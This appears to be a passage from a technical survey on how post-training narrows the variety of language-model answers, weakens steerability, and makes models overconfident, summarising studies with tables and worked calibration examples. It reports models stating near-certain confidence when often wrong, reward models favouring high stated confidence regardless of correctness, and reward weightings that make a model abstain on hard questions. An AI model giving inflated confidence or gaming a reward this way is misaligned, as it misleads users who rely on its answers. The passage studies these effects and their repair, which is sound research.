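The similarity scores also need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues use the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference, but any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and usually a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they identified the ideas, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In one of the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, 61% of all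 same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8. That share is still two to three times as high, but the difference is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

Counting ideas directly avoids the problem of interpreting similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what time was compared to in each of 750 metaphors from 15 recent models, and 80.5% mentioned a river. Among 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study, the figure was 90.2%. The answers were strongly concentrated, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Showing that models are less varied than people would require human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few from crowdworkers but discarded them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written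 most of them.

### Losing the ability to take the other side

All these studies sample answers to plain prompts, so they measure only a model's default behaviour. A narrow default may be harmless if the model can change its answer when asked. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether models keep this ability, which it calls steerability.

Researchers used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that expressed opposite sides of a cultural difference, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to choose the same side every time, then tested them on new questions. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), three models soon chose the trained side on nearly every question. The models also became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the opposite side, which they had done well before training.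 When the instruction failed on multiple-choice questions, the models chose the trained side regardless of which side the prompt requested.

The same decline occurred with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1, and it was worse when training let the policy move further from its starting point. It also spread to topics that the training did not cover. Steerability declined later in free-form answers, and some models could still argue for a side that they no longer picked from a list.

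Refusal explains little of this. Dierking and colleagues also asked the models which of the two answers expressed a given side, without asking them to adopt it. The models lost the ability to recognise the right answer at about the same rate, and on questions where they failed to recognise it, they rarely followed the instruction to adopt a side either.

Brief training on recognition questions alone raised both recognition and steerability from near zero to over 90% on new questions in the Llama 3.1 models that had lost both abilities. The models' default answers mostly stayed on the side they had learned in SFT. The quick recovery suggests that SFT had made the other point of view hard to reach but had not erased it. However, the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, which may explain part of the gain in steerability.

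These models were trained on only one value, with every label on the same side. The experiments show that preference tuning can damage steerability, but because commercial training mixes many aims, they do not show how much steerability a deployed model has lost.

Dierking and colleagues also propose setting a target for how often each point of view should appear by default, and penalising the policy for departing from it. At the optimum, each view's share is a weighted geometric average of the share RLHF would produce and the target share, rescaled so that the shares sum to one. If RLHF would give one side 99% and the target is an even split, equal weights give that side 91%. The method changes how often the model expresses each view but not which answers it prefers within a view. In two small experiments with Llama 3 8B, the method moved answers on one cultural difference closer to the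 target while training made the model favour one side of a different cultural difference.

### Can a better prompt restore the variety?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training determines the loss of variety and that changes at the time of use cannot repair it by themselves, but their evidence is narrower. When they made the Think models answer without reasoning first, variety did not recover on most tasks. They did not try prompting the models for varied answers, and they changed the sampling temperature only for the base model.

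Their per-task figures also contain an exception. Without reasoning, the final Think model's answers became more varied on all three summarisation tasks. On Reddit posts, the mean embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the share of summaries that a judge preferred to the reference fell from 38% to 13%, so much of the new variety may consist of bad summaries.

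Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by changing the prompt. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, they ask for five jokes with their probabilities, a method they call verbalized sampling. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. The most typical single joke is always the same one, but a typical set of jokes with probabilities should resemble the range in the pretraining data. The table shows mean embedding distance as a percentage, averaged over the models they tested.

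| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for one answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Ask for a list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Ask for a list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Human raters ranked the three prompts in the same order. Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. But asking for a plain list produces 59% to 89% of the improvement in the table, so asking for probabilities adds less than asking for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers in one list, or slightly worse.

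Answers collected in lists can also look more varied than they are. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers per prompt in lists of five. If a model returned the same five jokes in every list, 83% of the pairs of answers would still consist of two different jokes, so the mean distance would be high. The Vendi score would show the repetition because it could not exceed 5.

Rewording the prompt gives similarly ambiguous results. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling images, the effective rank of the pooled answers' embeddings rose from 44 to 120, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

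Changing the sampling method has been less successful. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, which discards tokens that are much less likely than the top one and so permits a higher temperature. It reduced near-duplicates, but most pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in variety over ordinary sampling, so min-p's failure is weak evidence that other sampling methods would fail.

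The two positions can be reconciled because a model's weights determine a separate distribution for every prompt. Tuning can narrow the distribution for "tell me a joke" even though a different prompt can still produce many jokes. Sampling the same plain prompt repeatedly, as in majority voting, doesn't bring back the lost variety, but changing the prompt can recover a good part of it, at least in creative writing. In the steerability experiments, however, even an explicit instruction failed after enough one-sided training, and only further training helped.

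Training can also teach a model to vary its answers on request. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method in which a model answers each prompt in six numbered roles. An answer earns a bonus for differing from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained Qwen3 8B model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. Without a role number, the model behaves as usual, which is preferable when a question has only one right answer.

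## Overconfidence in answer probabilities

A tuned model may often be wrong even when it appears certain, giving the same answer sixteen times out of sixteen. Before tuning, the probabilities a model assigns to its answers to factual questions usually match its accuracy quite well. After tuning, they are often too high. Part of the explanation is that pretraining penalises inaccurate probabilities and preference tuning does not, but this does not explain why the probabilities usually end up too high rather than too low.

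### Calibration and ECE

A model is calibrated if its answers are correct as often as its probabilities imply. For example, 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 should be correct. The model is overconfident if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy, as a single number. Researchers sort the answers by confidence into groups, usually ten, and calculate the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

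For example, a model answers 100 questions with two options each. It gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9 on half of them and 0.6 on the other half, and gets 45 and 30 right. Both gaps are zero, so the ECE is zero. Training then doubles all the logits. The model still chooses the same answers, but their probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.69:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.99| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.69| = 0.09

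ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It also does not measure usefulness, since a model that gives each of four options 25% on every question can have an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore often also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. In the example, the AUROC is 0.70 before and after the doubling.

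Some papers calculate expected calibration error (ECE) from the chosen answer only, while others use every option. If a model always gives one of four options a probability of 1 and is right 60% of the time, the ECE is 0.40 for the chosen answers but 0.20 over all options.

### Letters and meanings

On a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence is the probability of a single token, such as A or B. Next-token calibration is the agreement between this probability and the model's accuracy. Confidence is harder to measure on open-ended questions, because the probability of one answer is split among different strings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

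In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure semantic calibration. They sample 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, the confidence is 0.7. The model is semantically calibrated if, among all questions with a confidence of 0.7, the largest group is right 70% of the time.

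### From the GPT-4 plot to comparisons by stage

The best-known evidence that tuning harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

A year earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) had reported the same result from a short experiment at Anthropic. The largest pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but RLHF policies trained from them were not. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely restored calibration on three evaluations. With two options, this temperature turns a probability of 0.97 into 0.80. Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature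 cannot fix.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes base models as reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, and instruction tuning and RLHF as making calibration worse even when accuracy improves. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured accuracy and calibration in six recent open models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The tuned versions were on average 3.7 percentage points more accurate than the base versions, but their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.19, compared with 0.06 for the base versions. Formatting the question as a chat added almost 0.03 to ECE.

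ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.08 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, but from 0.06 to 0.38 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. In chat format, the Gemma model was right 58% of the time and had an ECE of 0.42, about what it would have if it gave every answer it chose a probability of 1. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options, but a model that was always certain and right 58% of the time would then have an ECE of only about 0.21, so the reported figure probably covers only the chosen answers.

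These comparisons measure the combined effect of all training after the base model, including SFT. To separate the stages, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one tuned with SFT, and one tuned with SFT and then DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated on open-ended questions, and the other two were better calibrated. This result comes from one model and one training recipe, although Slocum and colleagues also found worse calibration after DPO than after SFT on two multiple-choice benchmarks.

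### Why likelihood training calibrates

Pretraining minimises the log loss, which is minus the log-probability of the token that actually comes next. The log loss is a proper loss, meaning that a model gets the lowest average loss by using the true probabilities. Suppose a model gives its answers to a set of two-option questions a probability of 0.7, but only 60% are right. Its average loss is

−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats

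Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673 nats. Training should find such an easy improvement.

No real model reaches the true probabilities everywhere, but Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a model's predictions are still close to calibrated if no simple adjustment to them would lower the loss by much. The reverse also holds. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a short version of the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They multiply all probabilities above some threshold by a common factor, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The slope of the loss as this factor changes equals the calibration error at that threshold, so if the error is not zero, some change in the factor lowers the loss.

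Nakkiran and colleagues extend the equivalence to answers grouped by meaning, where an adjustment is harder to learn. To make all answers that mean "Paris" a little less likely, the model has to change the probabilities of its first token, so it needs some estimate of how likely its answer is to mean "Paris" before it has written anything. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when a base model can estimate the distribution of its own answers, even if it can't identify the correct one.

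They tested this by training small adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to predict that distribution from the question alone. On GSM8K, the better the adapter predicted it, the lower the underlying model's calibration error. In more than 650 evaluations on two mathematics and two trivia datasets, nearly all the base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, including models with fewer than a billion parameters.

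A proper loss protects against overconfidence only on data like the training data, and only while the loss on new data is not rising. Image classifiers often train on the same loss and can still be badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to developers who keep training because accuracy is still improving, even though the loss on new images has started to rise.

SFT also uses the log loss, but it calibrates the model to the answers in its training data, which may differ from the truth. Suppose a teacher model always gives a firm answer and is right 70% of the time. A student that learns to predict the teacher perfectly gives each of these answers a probability of 1, so it is calibrated to the teacher but overconfident about the facts by 30 percentage points.

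Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone can worsen calibration. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on TriviaQA. Calibration was worse after SFT alone and after reinforcement learning alone. In one model trained only with reinforcement learning, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.114 to 0.156. A model that had gone through both stages had a lower ECE than its base model, 0.120 against 0.146. The models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of each stage, but the results do not fit a simple rule that only reinforcement learning harms calibration.

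### What preference losses reward

The DPO loss is also a log loss, but it scores how well the DPO margin predicts which of two answers a rater will prefer. It does not compare the policy's probability for an answer with the chance that the answer is correct. If the policy becomes miscalibrated about facts, correcting this will not in general lower the DPO loss.

The lack of pressure to keep probabilities accurate explains why calibration can fail, but the probabilities could drift either up or down. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO, RLHF or RLVR, though it does not rule calibration out.

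Overconfidence needs a further explanation, and the obvious candidate is the sharpening built into the RLHF optimum. When β = 0.1 and the reference model gives two answers equal probability, the optimal policy gives 98% probability to the answer that 60% of raters prefer. If raters are right about such answers 60% of the time, even a policy that predicts their choices perfectly is overconfident by 38 percentage points.

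Rewarding correctness instead of preference can still make a model overconfident. Suppose the evidence available to a model gives one option a 60% chance of being right and the other 40%. A policy that samples the two options in these proportions is calibrated and earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always choosing the likelier option earns 0.60, so without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest average reward assigns that option a probability of 1.

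### From preferences to facts

This calculation applies directly only if the preference data contains the factual answers being tested, and most preference pairs are longer answers to open-ended requests. Training could therefore lead a policy to put nearly all its probability on one way of beginning an email without making it overconfident about the capital of Kazakhstan.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that preference collapse on the training pairs spreads to new pairs and then to multiple-choice questions, where the model favours one answer letter whether or not it is correct. Their calibration plots fit this explanation. However, they infer the spread from the overconfidence it is meant to explain, and they neither derive it nor measure preference collapse and calibration together.

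The best evidence that preference training affects a model's confidence about facts comes from Soft Preference Learning, where moderately weakening the sharpening in the DPO loss improved calibration on two multiple-choice benchmarks at similar accuracy. The squeezing effect could be one cause, because it raises the probability of whichever answer is already most likely under the model, even if that answer appears in no preference comparison. None of these experiments tests this explanation on factual questions.

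The carry-over also does not occur in every model. Xiao, Hou and colleagues deliberately chose poorly calibrated models, and they mention that the official Llama 3.1 8B model was decently calibrated in their tests. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found large differences in calibration between models on four tasks with fixed answer options, such as classifying news articles. The average ECE was 0.25 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and 0.04 for the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4.

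### Returning to likelihood training

If the loss of a proper objective allows the damage, restoring one should help. Xiao, Hou and colleagues fine-tuned four preference-tuned models, each on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct letter as the target. They tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same three sources and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in the fine-tuning. The table gives ECE for the chosen answers, in percent, and includes the results of fitting a single temperature instead of fine-tuning.

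| Model | Same sources: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC: before | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 13.3 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

Fine-tuning reduced ECE from 14–20% to 2–7% on questions from the same sources. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points, and open-ended chat quality stayed about the same. The fine-tuned OLMo 2 and Mistral models were also well calibrated on ARC, but for the other two models, scaling with a single temperature worked as well as fine-tuning or slightly better.

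The repair is ordinary SFT on correct answers, and adding a penalty on ECE made little difference. This supports the argument about proper losses, but it does not show what caused the overconfidence, because the same training would probably help a model that had become overconfident for another reason. Vicuna may be such a model. Xiao, Hou and colleagues list it as tuned with RLHF, but their appendix describes only fine-tuning on about 125,000 conversations shared by users. If that description is complete, Vicuna's ECE of 14% arose without preference tuning.

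Xie, Liu and Yao compared SFT, DPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO, using the same training data for each. They started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows average results across the four tasks with fixed options.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 82.0% | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| After SFT | 88.7% | 0.02 | 0.86 |
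| After GRPO | 85.5% | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| After DPO | 87.5% | 0.12 | 0.79 |

SFT almost eliminated the calibration error. The SFT data covered the same tasks as the test, which is where the theory predicts the greatest benefit. DPO and GRPO also lowered ECE, but the experiment could hardly have shown them causing overconfidence, because the starting model's confidence was already near the maximum. Its accuracy was 82% and its ECE was 0.16, so its average confidence was about 98%, assuming all of its miscalibration was overconfidence. On the same assumption, the DPO model's average confidence was about 99%. Its ECE fell because it got more answers right, so DPO did not repair overconfidence on these tasks.

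### Reasoning before answering

Language models can be miscalibrated without preference tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned step by step. On GSM8K, the most common answer among 50 samples per problem was almost always right, but many samples gave other answers. If 30 of 50 samples agree on each problem and the majority is right 98% of the time, the model's confidence is 0.60 and it is underconfident by 38 percentage points.

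The theory predicts this failure. A model can make the adjustments that would calibrate it only if it can predict its final answer when it writes the first token. It usually cannot do so when a problem takes several steps to solve, which is also when reasoning is useful.

Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct, a set of mostly competition-level problems. Comparing a base model that answers directly with a tuned model that reasons therefore mixes the effects of tuning and reasoning, which can push confidence in opposite directions. To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers have to compare models that answer in the same style.

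### Can one temperature undo the damage?

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, chosen to give the best calibration on a set of questions with known answers. It never changes which option the model ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. If it restores calibration, preference tuning may have changed only the scale of the logits and preserved the information about which answers are reliable.

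But a good ECE after scaling does not prove this. The table shows the earlier example of a model that answers 100 questions, half with 90% accuracy and half with 60%. In the last row, tuning has made the model equally confident in every answer.

| State of the model | Confidence on easier half | Confidence on harder half | ECE | ECE after best temperature | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
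| Logits doubled | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Equally sure of everything | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |

A temperature of about 4.2 lowers every probability in the last row to 0.75, which matches the overall accuracy. The ECE is then zero, but the probabilities no longer distinguish easier questions from harder ones. This loss shows up in the AUROC, and no temperature can reverse it.

The evidence on real models is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues used the same temperature for all three evaluations and judged the result by whole calibration curves, so their policies seem to have undergone mainly a change of scale. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that RLHF generally worsened both the ECE and the AUC of Llama-70B's probabilities. AUC here means the accuracy of the most confident answers, averaged over different cut-offs. A change of scale alone would not normally lower it,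 but a fall in overall accuracy would. Xie, Liu and Yao found that DPO barely changed AUROC on the four tasks with fixed options. The average over all seven of their tasks fell from 0.806 to 0.785, but nearly all of that fall came from GSM8K, where the model judged its own solutions.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues found that a single temperature removed 42% to 60% of the ECE on questions from the same sources, but only about an eighth for OLMo 2 on ARC. A well-chosen temperature can match average confidence to average accuracy, so the remaining error suggests that some answers were still overconfident and others had become underconfident, or that the temperature did not suit the test questions.

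Tuning may also sharpen some predictions more than others. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, train a small addition to the model that predicts a separate temperature for each token. They report calibration 10% to 50% better than with earlier methods on three benchmarks. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) adjusts the model and its calibration together, using an entropy term to counter overconfidence and the task loss to keep right answers distinguishable from wrong ones. When such methods succeed where a single temperature fails, the model may still contain information about how much to soften each prediction.

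### Accuracy and calibration together

Xiao, Hou and colleagues propose that a model above a certain accuracy cannot be perfectly calibrated. They set this threshold at the accuracy of a target model, defined as the most accurate model with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. A model below the threshold is "calibratable", which means it can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy. Above the threshold, developers have to trade accuracy against calibration.

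As evidence for this, they trained the four models on both the questions and the answers, with an explicit penalty on ECE. Accuracy on questions from the same sources rose by 17 to 23 percentage points, but ECE was 5% to 10%, higher than after the simpler repair. Accuracy on ARC was about the same as after the simpler repair.

The limit follows from how the target is defined and does not show that accuracy and calibration conflict. If a model could represent any distribution, as two of the theorems assume, the target would always be right and the limit would be 100%. Xiao, Hou and colleagues do not say where the limit lies for a real architecture. The limit can also be avoided for the ECE of chosen answers. If a model is right 83% of the time, giving each answer it chooses a probability of 0.83 and dividing the rest evenly among the other options reduces its ECE to zero without changing its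 choices or accuracy. The higher ECE in the experiment therefore shows only that this training did not achieve both accuracy and calibration.

Kalai and colleagues prove a different trade-off, between calibration and making no false statements. It applies to models that generate text, and the calibration in question is against the training text:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers / possible errors) − δ

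The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities fail to separate valid statements from random false ones, and δ is the calibration error at one threshold. If the model never learned a person's birthday, its probabilities cannot separate the true date from the other 364, so the misclassification rate is close to one half. The bound then implies that the model either errs almost every time or has a large δ. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output is far from the distribution of the training text.

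*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier form of this result, cites the GPT-4 plot as an example of post-training trading calibration for fewer false statements. But it adds that the plot shows calibration on a multiple-choice test, whereas the theory is about generated text. For multiple-choice questions with one correct answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that does not include δ. Poor calibration does not lower this bound on errors, so the trade-off cannot explain why GPT-4's calibration on such questions got worse.

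## Overconfidence in what the model says about itself

Most users never see the probabilities a model computes, so they judge its confidence by its wording or by the number it gives when asked how sure it is. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLHF inflates this stated confidence because reward models score answers higher when they express high confidence, whether or not the answers are right. The evidence for this bias in reward models is strong, but how much the bias affects a policy depends on whether the training prompts ask for confidence.

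### Stated and computed confidence

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia 50 times and reasons before each answer. It answers Canberra 30 times and Sydney 20 times, and ends every answer with "Confidence: 10 out of 10". Its stated confidence is 100%, but only 60% of its answers are Canberra. The probability it assigns to the answer's tokens can differ from both figures. Once the model has written a chain of reasoning that leads to Sydney, it gives the word "Sydney" a probability near 100%, although another chain might have led to Canberra.

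Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, they measured both the model's stated confidence and the average probability of its answer's tokens. The model was right 63% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37, so that confidence must have been close to 100% almost every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The average token probability was almost as overconfident, with an ECE of 0.36, but its AUROC was 0.72, so it contained information about likely errors that the stated confidence did not.

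*Just Ask for Calibration* found that the confidence scores RLHF models stated were better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. But a stated score is generated text and varies like any other text. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, found that a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to state its confidence gave different scores to answers with the same meaning.

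### The same answer with a different number

Leng and colleagues first asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They compared a Llama 3 8B model before and after PPO, and a Tulu 2 7B model before and after DPO. The confidence ratings were spread out before preference tuning and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

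To test whether reward models could cause this, they took better and worse answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. They added a prompt asking for confidence and attached a random number to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. The reward model then compared two copies of the same answer that differed only in the number.

The two main test models were ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and the DPO version of Tulu 2 7B, which assigns implicit rewards. Given two copies of an answer, both models consistently preferred the one with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair. When the worse answer had the higher score, the models preferred it to the better answer much more often than they did without scores. Every other reward model that Leng and colleagues tested had the same bias to some degree,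 though the bias was weaker when the prompt did not include a request for confidence.

Since the two copies are otherwise identical, differences in quality cannot explain the preference. But the test compares only high numbers with low ones, so it can't distinguish a preference for high confidence from a preference against low confidence.

### Raters or reward models?

Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores. Raters are therefore very unlikely to have directly taught the reward models to score a response higher for stating a confidence of 9 rather than 2. The reward models must have generalised from something else, possibly from how raters treat hedged wording.

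*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) looked for such a pattern in four preference datasets. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", appeared in 2.95% of rejected answers and 2.72% of chosen ones. Raters thus seem to dislike hedging slightly but not to favour strong claims of certainty. The differences are small, and the hedged answers may simply have been worse, since people tend to hedge when they don't know.

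A reward model trained on these datasets penalised hedging much more strongly than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that expressed certainty 0.82 and hedged openings −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a 99.7% chance of preferring the plain one, far above any preference in the raters' choices. Openings without an answer are unlike the reward model's training texts, so these scores may exaggerate how it treats full answers. Most likely, raters mildly dislike hedging and the reward model amplifies that bias, but neither study traces it from the raters to the reward model.

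A policy can sound certain without writing "I'm sure". Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants trivia questions with the beginning of an assistant's reply and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. Removing hedges in training would therefore be enough to make users overestimate the model's confidence.

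### Two corrections

The first correction by Leng and colleagues, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on answers with numbers attached. It should prefer high confidence for chosen answers and low confidence for rejected ones:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − ln σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, scores the remaining answer as r₀, and then adjusts the reward:

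reward = r₀ + 2 × (r₀ − running average) × (s − 0.5)

If the running average is 1, an answer with a score of 1.5 earns a reward of 1.9 when its confidence is 0.9, but 1.1 when its confidence is 0.1. An answer with a score of 0.5 earns 0.1 at the higher confidence and 0.9 at the lower.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. The last column gives scores on the chat benchmark MT-Bench. In the third row, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for confidence, but training used the original reward model.

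| Training | ECE, CommonsenseQA | ECE, TruthfulQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.55 | 7.34 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.54 | 8.00 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.52 | 7.81 |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.58 | 8.05 |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.349 | 0.49 | 7.87 |

Leng and colleagues describe ordinary PPO as harming calibration, but in this setting it lowered ECE on four of their six datasets. Accuracy rose more than stated confidence did. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 41% to 47%, while average confidence rose from about 87% to 89%, assuming all the miscalibration was overconfidence. When training included confidence prompts, average confidence reached about 99%. This larger increase is the best evidence that the reward model's bias carries over to the policy, because the reward model scored the stated numbers directly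 during that training.

Replacing the reward model with the retrained one lowered ECE on all six datasets, for both Llama and Mistral 7B. Answer quality changed little. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical requests, Llama scored 14.1 with PPO-M and 13.7 with PPO-C, compared with 14.6 for ordinary PPO. Raising the weight of the PPO-C adjustment from 0.5 to the usual 2 cut ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046 but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 14.7 to 13.7.

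Much of the improvement seems to come from lower stated confidence overall, not from better knowledge of which answers are wrong. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C had the lowest ECE but an AUROC slightly below chance, and PPO-M moved the most common confidence rating from 10 to 9. The PPO-C reward is also linear in the stated confidence s, so an intermediate value is never the best choice. A policy does best by stating 1 if it expects an above-average score and 0 otherwise.

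The PPO-M loss can also be added to DPO. For Mistral 7B, this reduced ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.177 to 0.051 and raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.62. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data alone reduced ECE to 0.116, so the new loss accounts for only part of the ECE reduction.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

When a program can check the answers, developers can reward calibration directly. The method of Damani and colleagues, RLCR, subtracts the Brier score, the squared error of the stated confidence q, from the reward for correctness. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

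reward = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 1 gives 0.20. In general, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the true chance p, and it is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the policy also maximises its average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

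On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered ECE to 0.03, from 0.37 with ordinary RLVR, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy from 72.9% to 72.7%. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an average ECE of 0.21 on six other datasets, worse than on HotpotQA but better than RLVR's 0.46. Asking the RLVR model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA ECE only to 0.34, so most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the reward. The RLVR model became almost uniformly certain even though this training used no preference data, so a biased reward model is not the only cause of overconfident statements.

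*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that some weightings of the two terms reward a model for answering wrongly. If the Brier score counts double, the best average reward for attempting a question is p − 2p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is negative whenever p is between 0 and 0.5. Writing "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0, so the model scores higher by doing that than by attempting a hard question. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs missing.

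| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

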